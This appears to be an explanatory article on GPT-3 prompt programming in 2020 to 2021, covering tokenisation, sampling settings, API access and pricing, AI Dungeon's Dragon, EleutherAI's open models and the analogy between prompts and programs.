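# GPT-3 prompt programming and the idea of prompts as programs, 2020 to 2021

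## GPT-3 and what a prompt does to it

GPT-3 is a language model that OpenAI described in May 2020 and soon afterwards opened to selected outside users through an online service. Given the beginning of a document, a language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. GPT-3 was not trained as an assistant and had no built-in way to tell a request from any other text. People used it for a task by writing the beginning of a document whose natural continuation was the result they wanted. To get a translation, for example, they could write an English sentence followed by the word "French:". The text they supplied is the prompt, and the text the model generated after it is the completion.

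GPT-3 could fail at a task with one wording of the prompt and succeed with another, with no change to the model itself. In 2020 and 2021, some users began to call the writing and revising of prompts "prompt programming". GPT-3 and its scores are now outdated, but the procedure that turns a prompt into a completion is simple enough to follow by hand, and most of the ideas people formed about prompts in those years start from it.

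### From prompt to completion

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a single task, predicting the next token. A token is the unit of text the model works in, often a word or part of a word. During training the model computes a probability for each possible next token in a passage. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its output, so that the token which really came next gets a higher probability. Multiplying the predictions together gives a probability for a whole text:

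P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". A prompt fixes the first several tokens, so the model computes every later term given the prompt. That is all a prompt does mechanically, and it doesn't change the weights. According to *Create completion*, OpenAI's current reference page for this kind of request, if the user sends no prompt, the model generates text as if from the start of a new document.

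The tokens come from byte-pair encoding, a compression method. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the 2019 paper on GPT-2, Radford, Wu and colleagues used a version that starts with the 256 possible bytes and repeatedly merges sequences that often occur together, up to a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. GPT-3 kept this scheme. A common word gets its own token, while a rare one is split into several. The model receives only the tokens' numbers and has no direct access to the letters inside them.

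*…or what I should have known before I jumped in* (2021), a series of posts by a new GPT-3 user at the software consultancy Scott Logic, works through an example with the prompt "Once upon a". Encoding turns the prompt into three tokens, numbered 7454, 2402 and 257. The model takes these numbers and returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In the second post, the top three are " time" at 96.45%, " Time" at 0.67% and " midnight" at 0.31%. A step outside the model then picks one. If it picks " time", which is number 640, the program adds that to the list and runs the model again on all four numbers. The next token in the example is a comma. The loop continues until the completion reaches a length the user has set or produces a stop sequence, a string the user has chosen in advance to end the completion.

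Only the text carries over from one round to the next. The model treats a token it has just generated the same way as the tokens the user typed, so one odd choice early on can shift everything after it. GPT-3's context window, the most text it could take into account at once, was 2,048 tokens, or a few pages of English, and the prompt and the completion had to share it.

A GPT-3 token can include the space before a word, so ending a prompt with a space could change the completion in a way that puzzled newcomers. The string "text" is token 5239, while " text", with a space in front, is token 2420. If a user typed "Once upon a " with a space at the end, that space became a separate token. A person would still write "time" next, but in the training data the space is almost always part of the token " time", so the sequence with a separate space was rare. Scott Logic reports that the most likely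 next token was then a tab.

### Temperature, top-p and best-of

GPT-3 computes the same next-token probabilities from the same tokens. Its completions varied because of sampling, which means choosing each token at random according to those probabilities, usually after some adjustment.

Always taking the most likely token works badly for open-ended writing. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, gave GPT-2 the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes and searched for a highly probable continuation. The result repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. They found that each repetition of a phrase makes another more likely, so a loop is hard to leave. Sampling directly from the model's probabilities produced incoherent text instead. They attributed this to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that are each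 very improbable but together get picked too often.

Temperature is one adjustment. The model's raw output is a score *u* for each token, and the temperature *t* divides the scores before they become probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(uᵢ / t) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / t)

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities alone. A lower one widens the gaps between them, and as *t* approaches 0 the top token takes everything. The same result comes from raising each probability to the power 1/*t* and rescaling so that they add up to 100%. At a temperature of 0.5 that means squaring. Suppose, with invented figures, that the story has reached "a princess lived in a" and only four tokens are possible:

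| Next token | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| " castle" | 50% | 72.5% |
| " tower" | 25% | 18.1% |
| " cottage" | 15% | 6.5% |
| " swamp" | 10% | 2.9% |

At the lower temperature, the swamp comes up in about one story in 34 instead of one in ten. The temperature makes little visible difference after "Once upon a", because " time" is already about 311 times as likely as " midnight". Halving the temperature raises that ratio to nearly 97,000. Users generally set the temperature low for questions with one right answer and higher for fiction.

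Holtzman and colleagues proposed top-p, or nucleus, sampling to deal with the tail. It keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, gives every other token a probability of zero, and rescales the probabilities of the tokens it kept. With *p* at 0.9 and the temperature at 1, the princess can live in a castle (55.6%), a tower (27.8%) or a cottage (16.7%), but no longer in a swamp. After "Once upon a", the same setting leaves only " time". Holtzman and colleagues preferred this to the older top-k method, which keeps a fixed number of tokens, because the number of reasonable continuations varies widely within a text. A small *k* makes the text bland where many words would fit, and a large *k* lets in nonsense where only one would.

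OpenAI's service could also return the probabilities as logarithms. A probability of 10% is a log-probability of −2.303, and certainty is 0. Logarithms are convenient because they turn the probability of a sequence, which is a product, into a sum. The log-probabilities also helped users diagnose wrong answers. A wrong answer might be an unlucky draw from a distribution that favoured the right one, or the right answer might have had almost no probability, and a user who read only the completions could not easily tell which. Scott Logic noticed that the service also returned log-probabilities for the tokens of the prompt.

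The best-of setting used these numbers to rank completions. The service generated several independently and returned the one with the highest score. Scott Logic describes the score as the cumulative probability of the whole completion, while OpenAI now gives it as the log-probability per token. The two measures can rank completions differently, because each extra token lowers the cumulative probability, which favours short completions. Ranking can find completions that would be missed by choosing the most likely token at each step, since those choices don't always lead to the most likely text overall. In tests of the chatbot Meena, *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020) found that picking the best of 20 sampled replies raised a score for sensible and specific answers by about ten percentage points over a single sample. The case for ranking is weaker for stories and poems than for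 dialogue, given what Holtzman and colleagues found about very probable text.

### How people had used GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model of the same kind, in February 2019. It was trained to predict the next word in 40 GB of internet text (OpenAI, *Better language models and their implications*, 2019). The largest version had 1.5 billion weights and a context window of 1,024 tokens.

Radford and colleagues suspected that a model trained this way would learn to do tasks because ordinary web pages contain demonstrations of them. Their training data included news stories that quoted a sentence in French and followed it with "which translates as" and the English. To predict such a page well, a model has to do some translating. So they tried to get the model to do tasks using text alone. For summaries, they put "TL;DR:" (short for "too long; didn't read", which writers place before a summary)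 after a news article, generated 100 tokens and kept the first three sentences. These scored 21.4 on a measure of word overlap with human summaries, compared with 15.0 without the "TL;DR:". Adding those six characters changed what the model did, but the result was barely better than picking three sentences at random from the article, which scored 21.0, and much worse than copying the first three, which scored 31.6.

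To test translation, Radford and colleagues filled the prompt with pairs in the form "english sentence = french sentence" and ended it with a new English sentence and an equals sign. GPT-2 scored 5 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, which was slightly worse than replacing each word using an automatically built dictionary. From French into English it scored 11.5, while the best system trained without paired translations scored 33.5. Even so, the result surprised them, because they had filtered out pages in other languages and only about 10 MB of French remained.

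The GPT-2 paper, "Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners", acknowledged that the model's ability to do tasks without further training was not ready for practical use. People who wanted a particular kind of text from GPT-2 mostly fine-tuned it, which meant changing its weights by training it further on a collection of such text. A prompt alone gave them little control. GPT-2 might continue the opening of a poem for a few lines and then switch to a news article.

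### GPT-3 in the 2020 paper

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, built GPT-3 with nearly the same design as GPT-2 but more than a hundred times as many weights, 175 billion in all. They also trained seven smaller versions, down to 125 million weights, to measure the effect of size. Every version trained on 300 billion tokens. About 60% of that text came from a filtered copy of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and 22% from an enlarged version of GPT-2's web collection. Two sets of books supplied 8% each and English Wikipedia 3%. The researchers used the sources they judged better more heavily, so training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times on average but through less than half of the filtered Common Crawl.

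They did not fine-tune GPT-3 at all. They specified every task in the prompt, and distinguished three ways of doing so:

- Zero-shot: the prompt holds an instruction in ordinary language and no solved examples.
- One-shot: the prompt holds one solved example along with a description of the task.
- Few-shot: the prompt holds as many solved examples as fit in the context window, typically 10 to 100, followed by a new case for the model to complete.

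The weights stay fixed in all three, whereas fine-tuning changes them, typically using thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. To score multiple-choice questions, Brown and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to the listed answers. For free answers, they searched for a likely completion. Neither method uses the random sampling described above.

Examples in the prompt often helped a lot. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. The few-shot score beat those of fine-tuned models that also had no documents to consult. On WebQuestions, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 14.4% zero-shot to 25.3% one-shot and 41.5% few-shot.

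In the LAMBADA test, a model must supply the last word of a passage. GPT-2 often gave words that could continue the sentence but not end it, because nothing in its input indicated that exactly one word was missing. Radford and colleagues added an external filter that banned certain common words. Brown and colleagues instead rewrote the passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises and put solved ones in the prompt. GPT-3 then scored 86.4%, compared with 76.2% zero-shot in a different format. With only one solved exercise it scored 72.5%, worse than with none, perhaps because one example was too few to establish the pattern. The same few-shot format lowered the smallest model's score by almost 20 points, so the examples helped only if the model was large enough to use them.

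Brown and colleagues read this as a form of meta-learning, or learning to learn, with two loops. In the outer loop, training, the model acquires a broad range of skills and pattern-recognition abilities. In the inner loop, it uses these to adapt to a task or recognise it while processing a single prompt. They called the inner loop in-context learning. As evidence, they reported that few-shot scores, averaged over 42 benchmarks, rose faster with model size than zero-shot scores did, though they warned against treating that average as a rigorous measure. "Learning" is a strong word for a process that leaves the weights unchanged, and critics soon argued that examples only point the model to a task it already knows. Brown and colleagues had allowed for this view in a footnote, where they explained that their terms were meant to stay neutral on whether the model learns a new task from the prompt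 or recognises one from training.

### Base models and chat models

GPT-3, as Brown and colleagues described it, is a base model, trained only to predict the next token. The chat models that most people use in 2026 start out the same way, and 2025 lecture slides from UMass still describe GPT, Claude and Llama as generating one token at a time from left to right. But chat models are then trained further. *Language models, the chat format and tokens*, a lesson in an online course, distinguishes the base model from the "instruction tuned" model, which developers have also trained to follow instructions. A chat model asked "What is the capital of France?" will answer. A base model may answer too, but it may just as well produce a second question, because lists of questions are common on the web and the prompt looks like the start of one.

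The input is also formatted differently. In the example in the University of Cambridge's *Introduction to the OpenAI API*, a chat request has labelled parts: a system message that tells the model it is the poet Bashō, and a user message that asks for a haiku about a samurai cat. Software joins such messages into one sequence of tokens, with markers that show who is speaking, and the model continues the sequence. GPT-3's users had only a single box of text, and if a task needed a speaker, a question or a list of rules, they wrote those into the document themselves.

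## Access to GPT-3 and the open models built to match it

OpenAI did not publish GPT-3's weights, so in 2020 and 2021 people used the model through OpenAI's paid service or through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game. From March 2021 they could also download and run smaller models from EleutherAI, a group of volunteer researchers trying to replicate GPT-3. These options differed in how closely a user could examine the model's response to a prompt.

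### The API beta and its terms

On June 11, 2020, OpenAI opened a private beta of its API (application programming interface), which let a user's software send a prompt to OpenAI's computers and get a completion back. People had to apply for access. The beta began as a free two-month trial, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020). Academics had a separate programme. By September 2020 it had tens of thousands of applicants, but OpenAI was admitting very few of them and gave priority to work on fairness and representation (OpenAI, 2020).

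OpenAI said it sold access instead of publishing the weights because it needed the revenue and because few organisations could afford to run the largest models themselves. It also said it could cut off a customer who misused the API, but could not take back weights once people had copied them.

Because of that concern about misuse, OpenAI banned harassment, spam, radicalisation and astroturfing (faking grassroots support), and it reviewed every application before its developer could launch it. Reviewers asked how open-ended the application was. OpenAI considered a product especially open to misuse if anyone could enter any prompt and get large amounts of text back, as they might on a public web page for trying out prompts. It suggested limits on length and topic, content filters, or having a person check the output.

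The free period ended on October 1, 2020. Synced's *Is OpenAI's GPT-3 API Beta Pricing Too Rich for Researchers?* (2020) reports that the new prices became public when the independent writer Gwern Branwen posted them on Reddit. A user could pay $100 a month for 2 million tokens (5 cents per 1,000) or $400 for 10 million (4 cents per 1,000). Larger customers negotiated their own price. The Next Web also reported a free allowance of 100,000 tokens, which expired after three months, and a charge of 8 cents for each extra 1,000 tokens on the $100 plan.

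OpenAI counted tokens in both the prompt and the completion, so a user with a few-shot prompt paid for all its examples again with every request. On the $100 plan, a request that filled GPT-3's 2,048-token context window cost about 10 cents. The free allowance covered 48 such requests.

Murat Ayfer ran PhilosopherAI.com, which used GPT-3 to write philosophical arguments on topics visitors entered. He said on Reddit that the site had received about 750,000 queries and that roughly half had passed the content filter. Each answer used about 1,000 tokens because he chained several prompts together, and he estimated the total at 400 million tokens in two or three weeks. Synced quoted him as expecting a bill of at least $4,000 a month. At the rate of OpenAI's $400 plan, 400 million tokens would have cost $16,000.

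The waiting list lasted a little over 17 months, until November 18, 2021, when OpenAI (2021) let developers in supported countries sign up and start immediately. Developers in some countries, including Cuba, Iran and Russia, still had no access, according to AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021). OpenAI continued to review applications before they launched and published a longer list of banned content, which included text meant to influence elections. The list also included adult material, because OpenAI's systems could not yet reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones. By then OpenAI was also offering its Instruct Series, models that followed instructions more closely than the original GPT-3. Many people who signed up after the waiting list ended may therefore have had less need for the tricks that earlier users worked out on the base model.

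### AI Dungeon's "Dragon" model

In July 2020 AI Dungeon, a text game in which the player types an action and a language model writes what happens next, offered paying subscribers a version of GPT-3 called Dragon. The game had previously run on GPT-2. Players could write their own opening instead of choosing a ready-made setting, so any subscriber could type in a prompt and read a continuation without waiting for OpenAI's approval. That August, a Twitter user told Nick Walton, who built the first version of the game, that they were seeing more demonstrations of GPT-3 from AI Dungeon than from the official API.

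Walton thought the game was a poor test of GPT-3. Posting as nickwalton00 (2020), he explained that when a player began with a custom prompt, GPT-2 wrote a passage that the game added before the player's first action. He did this to stop people from using the game as a back door to the API. Someone who typed in a question and judged GPT-3 by the first reply was therefore judging GPT-2. GPT-2's passage could also affect later replies, because it stayed in the story and Dragon continued from it.

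A subscriber complained that they had paid specifically for GPT-3. Walton answered that the substitution affected an extremely small number of requests and that GPT-3 ran essentially the whole game. That may have been true for ordinary players, but people testing GPT-3 were unusually likely to write a custom prompt and read the first output.

nickwalton00 also listed changes that affected later replies:

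- AI Dungeon had fine-tuned the model on text adventures. Its weights therefore differed from those of the GPT-3 in the API, and it had been pushed towards one kind of story.
- The game used only about the last 1,000 tokens of the text, roughly half of GPT-3's context window. A long few-shot prompt would lose its earliest examples.
- The game disabled certain tokens, partly for safety. An answer that needed one of them could not appear.
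- The game trimmed the output, for example by removing an unfinished sentence at the end.

Players also lacked most of the API's sampling controls, including best-of. Dragon doing something well was fairly good evidence that GPT-3 could do it too, since these changes were unlikely to have added new abilities. Failures were much weaker evidence of what GPT-3 couldn't do, though some of its early critics relied on failures in AI Dungeon.

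In March 2021 many players reported a sudden drop in Dragon's quality. One complained that the game forgot his character's name and gender and gave the name to other characters. Players also objected to the company's filtering of their stories. In May 2021 someone examined the original fine-tuning data and found poor writing, some of it depicting rape and child abuse. That data probably explains several of Dragon's odd behaviors, such as its frequent violent endings and the unprompted appearances of a character called Count Grey. By 2024, according to AI Dungeon's *About our Premium AI Models*, the name "Dragon" referred to a model with 17 billion weights from another company, AI21, instead of GPT-3.

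### EleutherAI and the Pile

Brown and colleagues had described GPT-3's design in detail, but OpenAI released neither the training text nor the weights. EleutherAI therefore began by assembling its own dataset, the Pile, which it described in a 2020 paper. The Pile contains more than 825 GiB of text from 22 sources.

The Pile includes web pages, books and Wikipedia, which GPT-3 had also trained on, as well as medical papers, legal texts, patents, program code, film subtitles, chat logs and the emails of the energy company Enron. Before training, EleutherAI formatted its copy of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, as questions and answers. A prompt in that format might therefore work better on a model trained on the Pile than on GPT-3, for reasons unrelated to model size. In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) called the training data "almost certainly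 the biggest known unknown factor" in comparisons with GPT-3.

EleutherAI trained three generations of models on the Pile. For GPT-Neo, the table lists the largest model. The figures in the last column are based on two bytes per weight, a common format for running models.

| Model | Available from | Weights | Size relative to GPT-3 | Memory for the weights alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | March 2021 | 2.7 billion | 1/65 | 5.4 GB |
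| GPT-J-6B | June 2021 | 6 billion | 1/29 | 12 GB |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 20 billion | 1/9 | 40 GB |
| GPT-3 | June 2020, API only | 175 billion | 1 | 350 GB |

GPT-J's weights could fit on a single graphics card with 16 GB of memory. GPT-NeoX-20B needed data-centre hardware or several cards, so running it cost money even though its weights were free.

Black and colleagues trained GPT-NeoX-20B on 96 Nvidia A100 processors, eight in each of twelve servers. The model was too big to train on a single processor, so they divided the work within each layer between two processors and spread the 44 layers over four pairs. One copy of the model therefore occupied a whole server, and twelve copies could work on different text at the same time. Searching for the best training settings was impractical at this size, so they used the values in the GPT-3 paper as a guide.

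GPT-NeoX-20B trained for 150,000 steps of about 3.15 million tokens each, a total of roughly 470 billion tokens, compared with 300 billion for GPT-3. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens, and by that measure GPT-NeoX-20B took a little under a fifth as much as GPT-3.

GPT-NeoX-20B also used a different tokeniser from GPT-J, with a new vocabulary that EleutherAI built from the Pile. This tokeniser has single tokens for runs of up to 24 spaces, so indented code takes fewer tokens. Unlike GPT-2's tokeniser, it treats a word at the start of a text as if a space came before it. A prompt copied from GPT-3 to GPT-NeoX-20B could therefore become a different sequence of tokens.

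### How close the copies came

EleutherAI's models shared GPT-3's general design and were trained on more tokens, but they were smaller. This limits what they can show about GPT-3, because Brown and colleagues had found that larger models make better use of examples in a prompt. A few-shot prompt that fails on GPT-J might still work on GPT-3, which is 29 times as large.

GPT-NeoX-20B compared more favourably with smaller GPT-3 models. Black and colleagues reported that it gained far more from five solved examples than GPT-3 models of similar size did, although OpenAI had not confirmed the sizes of the models in its API. On a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, examples in the prompt helped both GPT-NeoX-20B and the FairSeq models, another openly available family. The test's creators had found that examples did not help GPT-3. GPT-J also gained more from examples than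 GPT-3 models did, so Black and colleagues suspected that the Pile was responsible.

Black and colleagues' comparison of gains from examples is interesting but fairly thin evidence about GPT-3. They could afford to run GPT-3 only zero-shot and took its five-shot scores on the academic questions from the earlier paper, so the comparison rests mainly on one test, with different people running each side. It also can't separate the effect of the Pile from that of the longer training. The cost of long prompts, which Ayfer had worried about for his website, was also limiting research.

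EleutherAI also disagreed with OpenAI about whether to publish weights. Black and colleagues argued that keeping weights private does not do enough to prevent misuse, and that it mostly stops outside researchers from studying large models, including for safety. They released GPT-NeoX-20B, along with its training and evaluation code, under a permissive licence that lets people use and modify the model with few conditions. OpenAI's point about control still holds, since EleutherAI can't withdraw a model that people have downloaded. But OpenAI could only control access to its own models, and less than two years after the API opened, outsiders had built a model larger than every one in the GPT-3 paper except the largest.

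### Log-probabilities, repeatable runs and weights

API users could control every token of the prompt, choose the sampling settings and read log-probabilities, while Dragon's players saw little more than the replies. But API users couldn't be sure that the model stayed the same. OpenAI said at launch that it was "constantly upgrading" its technology. If a prompt gave different results a few months later, users couldn't examine the weights to see whether the model had changed.

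A downloaded model stays the same until its owner changes it. Two researchers with the same weights, software and random seed can reproduce each other's completions almost exactly. They can also get a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and record or alter the numbers the model computes internally as it predicts the next token. EleutherAI also released about 150 partly trained versions of GPT-NeoX-20B, saved every 1,000 training steps, so researchers can see when in training a given prompt starts to work.

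EleutherAI also published the Pile, so researchers could search the training text for a test question or for documents laid out like a prompt. Nobody outside OpenAI could do this for GPT-3. This gap matters because determining whether a prompt taught a model a task requires knowing whether the task already appeared in the training text.

Megatron-11B, another model larger than GPT-2, had public weights, but Black and colleagues left it out of their tests because they could not get its published code to work.

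### What still runs in late 2026

The original GPT-3 is no longer available through OpenAI's standard API. In July 2023 OpenAI announced the retirement of its four base models, ada, babbage, curie and davinci, and it shut them down on January 4, 2024. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the price of davinci, the largest, had fallen to $20 per million tokens by then. The company has not released the weights since. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI released no open-weight language model between GPT-2 and August 2025, when it released two new ones.

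OpenAI replaced the four base models with two others, babbage-002 and davinci-002. People could prompt davinci-002 in the old way for a tenth of davinci's final price, but it was a different model. According to OpenAI's *davinci-002*, the model's knowledge cutoff was September 2021, more than a year after GPT-3 appeared, so its training text could have included web pages about GPT-3 and the prompts people had written for it.

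These replacements have also been withdrawn. Microsoft lists both as retired from its Azure service on January 27, 2025. OpenAI set their shutdown for September 28, 2026, and that of their fine-tuned versions for October 23. By November, OpenAI had dropped both models from its price list. Some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown through OpenAI's sales team.

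Anyone with a copy of the weights can still run GPT-2, GPT-Neo, GPT-J-6B and GPT-NeoX-20B and see how they respond to a prompt from 2020. The only evidence the public still has of GPT-3's own responses is the completions and scores that people saved at the time.

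## The prompt as a program

When OpenAI launched the API, it told users that they could "program" GPT-3 by showing it a few examples of what they wanted. A month later, Arram Sabeti used the same word in *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality* (2020), and both he and OpenAI put it in quotation marks. He wrote that users could set the model a new task just by giving it some text, without retraining it on thousands of examples or having any technical knowledge.

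The writer Gwern Branwen took the comparison more literally. He described the prompt as a program in ordinary language, and "prompt programming" as the work of writing it, trying it and rewriting it until the model does the task. A conventional programmer has to work out every step of a procedure, and someone who trains a neural network has to collect data that contains the right answers. According to Branwen, a GPT-3 user has to describe the result instead. Branwen revised his text for years, so its present wording is poor evidence of what he thought in 2020. However, a programmer summarized his main observation in *Fun with GPT-3*, a post dated July 18, 2020, writing that GPT-3 can do well on many different tasks with the right prompt.

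In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (February 2021), Reynolds and McDonell gathered and extended methods that people had mostly shared on blogs and social media. They described writing prompts as "programming in natural language" and argued that anyone fluent in a language could now be a programmer. They also warned that natural language is much more complex and far less exact than a programming language.

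### Four premises

The analogy rests on four premises, though none of these writers set them out as a list:

1. The model's weights are fixed, so the input selects what the model does.
2. The input can state a task and define new terms.
3. Instructions compose, meaning that the result of one can be the input to another.
4. People can debug a prompt and reuse it.

All four hold for an ordinary computer. Its processor stays the same whether it runs a spreadsheet or a chess game, and only the program differs. GPT-3's weights likewise stayed the same whether the model was translating or writing verse.

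Branwen compared the weights to a compiler, software that translates source code into instructions a machine can execute. In this analogy, the prompt is the source code, and the compiled program is the set of temporary numbers the model computes, layer by layer, as it processes the prompt. These numbers differ for every prompt and disappear afterwards, but Branwen thought that they, more than the stored weights, were the real GPT-3.

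Comparing prompts to programs helps explain how one fixed network can do so many things, but is less helpful for explaining what a prompt means. A programming language has published rules for what each statement does, and a compiler that breaks them has a bug. Nobody could write such rules for GPT-3. An interpreter executes source code as it goes and leaves no compiled program behind. It may also be a closer match than a compiler, because GPT-3 takes each token it generates as further input.

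A prompt can define new terms. Brown and colleagues told GPT-3 that to do a "farduddle", a word they had invented, means to jump up and down really fast, and asked for a sentence containing the word. GPT-3 wrote about a little sister who got excited during a game of tag and "started doing these crazy farduddles". The word had no established use for the model to copy, so the definition in the prompt must have shaped the answer.

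For tasks the model had already learned, a prompt could be much shorter than a conventional program. Reynolds and McDonell borrowed the term "signifier" from semiotics, the study of signs, for any pattern of text that brings out the behaviour the user wants. It can be the name of a task, such as "translate", or a longer description, such as a request to rephrase a paragraph for a second-grader with an emphasis on real-world applications. It can also be layout alone. If a French sentence labelled "French:" is followed by the label "English:", a translation is the obvious continuation, even though the prompt doesn't request one. Reynolds and McDonell wrote that a signifier "calls functions" the model has already learned, as a line of code might call a function from a library, so none of these examples has to explain how to do the task. "Translate French to English" stands for an endless list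 of French phrases and their translations, much as a formula can stand for an infinite sequence of numbers.

### A docstring read as nested calls

An expanded online version of Reynolds and McDonell's argument applies this idea to a docstring, a short description of what a piece of Python code does. The line starts with "A function that takes a list of integers" and adds that this function "returns the sum of the even numbers in the list". Given this line, the model should continue with the code. The phrases call on different learned abilities, and some of them work on the results of others:

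| Phrase | Ability it calls on | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| "a function" | Setting up a Python function | The rest of the description |
| "that takes a list of integers" | Naming an input and its type | The list the function will receive |
| "returns" | Handing back a result | The sum |
| "the sum of" | Adding numbers | The even numbers |
| "the even numbers" | Picking out numbers divisible by two | The list |
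| "in the list" | Referring back to something already named | The function's input |

Written as nested calls, the second half of the line is `returns(sum(even_numbers(list)))`. The innermost call comes first. If the list is 3, 4, 7 and 10, picking out the even numbers leaves 4 and 10, and adding them gives 14. A correct completion would express the same nesting in Python:

`def sum_even(numbers): return sum(n for n in numbers if n % 2 == 0)`

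The order of phrases in a prompt matters, as it does in code. The sum of the squares of 1, 2 and 3 is 14, but the square of their sum is 36.

A writer can leave out more in English than in Python. Dropping "in the list" would probably make no difference, because the even numbers could not come from anywhere else, but leaving the list out of the Python version would stop the program with an error. The English line can also be divided into calls in more than one way. A reader could use larger pieces than the table does, or treat every word as a signifier, whereas Python's grammar allows only one division.

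In this example, the phrase "the sum of" prompts the model to write code for adding, and Python does the arithmetic later. GPT-3 was not especially good at writing Python, and the model in OpenAI's code demonstrations seems to have had further training on code from GitHub. So the docstring illustrates how instructions can nest, but it is weak evidence that GPT-3 followed nested instructions reliably.

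In one of Reynolds and McDonell's own examples, GPT-3 failed to evaluate a nested function call. They defined f(x) as x*x and asked for f(f(3)), which is 9*9, or 81. GPT-3 correctly wrote that f(3) is 9 but gave 27 as its answer. A Python programmer can rely on nesting to any reasonable depth without testing each case, but GPT-3 users had to find out by trial which combinations worked.

### Random output, silent failures and other differences

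Random output is the most visible difference from ordinary software, but probably not the most serious. Many conventional programs use random numbers, and a GPT-3 user could set the temperature to 0, as Reynolds and McDonell did for some of their examples. Even then, results could vary for reasons a user couldn't see. A passage that GPT-3 had just generated might consist of different tokens from the same passage typed in by hand, so identical-looking text could lead to different completions. The premise that the input selects the behaviour therefore needs qualifying, because the sampling settings and the version of the model also affect the result.

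Small changes in wording caused more trouble. Sabeti had GPT-3 write story openings from four slightly different prompts, five times each, to show how widely the quality could differ. A Python programmer can rename a variable throughout a program or reword a comment without changing what the program does. GPT-3's users had no such safe edits, because any change to the text changed the input to every later prediction.

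Words in a prompt also have no fixed meaning. `sum` does the same thing in every Python program unless a programmer redefines it, but the effect of a phrase in a prompt depends on the text around it. One user who asked GPT-3 for "Haiku by Bashō" had to add "translated into English", because Bashō wrote in Japanese. Reynolds and McDonell's general remedy was wording that rules out continuations the user doesn't want. Branwen accepted that this differed from regular programming. He compared it to tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and can't fully put into rules.

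When a Python program can't continue, it stops and prints an error message that usually identifies the line. GPT-3 returned text even when a prompt failed. In Reynolds and McDonell's translation tests, some prompts produced another French sentence instead of an English one. Others produced a row of underscores, as if the page were a worksheet for a student to fill in. Both are sensible continuations of some document, and nothing marked them as failures. An average score doesn't separate these outputs, which aren't attempts at translation, from poor translations. Reynolds and McDonell recommended reporting scores both with and without such outputs where possible.

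Users could still do something like debugging. The log-probabilities helped them find where a completion had gone wrong, but not why, and the usual fix was to edit the prompt and try again. In *Fun with GPT-3*, for instance, the programmer suspected that more text in the underlying prompt would improve a chatbot called Learn from Anyone. Branwen thought people should develop and test prompts and keep track of their versions, as they do with code.

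Reuse worked well as long as the model stayed the same. Reynolds and McDonell's "French:" and "English:" prompt has a slot for the French sentence, which makes it a template much like a function with one parameter. Moving a prompt to another model was riskier. They tested prompts on Babbage and Curie, two of the smaller GPT-3 models in the API, and scored the translations with BLEU:

| Prompt | Babbage | Curie |
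|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 paper's format, ten solved examples | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| "French:" and "English:" labels, no examples | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Description of a "masterful French translator", no examples | 26.5 | 32.9 |

The plain labels came last on Babbage and first on Curie. These scores cover only one task, and Reynolds and McDonell did not analyse how they were distributed, so the small gaps on Babbage may mean little. But the plain labels gained almost ten points between Babbage and Curie, while the ten-example prompt gained less than three. Someone moving a prompt to a better model had to test the alternatives again, whereas a programmer expects Python code to give the same answers on a faster computer.

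Reynolds and McDonell also had trouble reproducing published results. The GPT-3 paper reported a score of 31.4 with one solved example in the prompt for the model they took to be Curie, but they scored 24.1 with the same prompt format. They suggested that OpenAI might have changed the API or used settings it hadn't described.

Finally, a GPT-3 prompt has no boundary between instructions and data, whereas a conventional program can usually keep the text it processes apart from its own code. GPT-3 received one sequence of tokens, and any part of it could affect how the model continued. When Reynolds and McDonell added one solved example to the "French:" and "English:" prompt, Curie's score fell from 33.3 to 27.6. They read the outputs and found that the model was treating the example's content as part of a continuing story. Branwen remarked that where there is prompt programming there must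 also be "prompt hacking", and gave AI Dungeon's players as an early example.

### Fine-tuning, search queries and optimised prompts

Prompt programming differs from fine-tuning, which OpenAI mentioned in its launch announcement as a separate way to improve performance on a specific task. The beta's users could not yet fine-tune the model in mid-June 2020. Fine-tuning produces a new model that someone has to store and run, whereas a prompt leaves the model unchanged, and the user can replace the prompt in seconds.

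Like a prompt, a search query is a short text that a user rewords until the results improve. But a search engine selects from existing documents, while a language model generates new text from a prompt. OpenAI's API offered both text generation and a search function, which took a query and a list of possible results and returned the closest match. When Andrew Mayne searched the seven basic plots of storytelling for "E.T.", it returned "Voyage and Return". Habits from search engines could lead users to write worse prompts. GPT-2 users had tried to steer the model by putting a string of keywords in front of the text. With GPT-3 this seemed to help less and sometimes made the output worse, since few real documents begin that way.

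Researchers also used computers to find prompts. Reynolds and McDonell mentioned two such methods in passing, but both test the idea that a prompt is a program in natural language. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) began with placeholder tokens next to the input. It used the model's gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would affect the output, to estimate which replacement tokens would make the right answers more probable. It then tested the best candidates, kept any improvement and repeated the process. One prompt it found for judging whether a film review was positive was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally".

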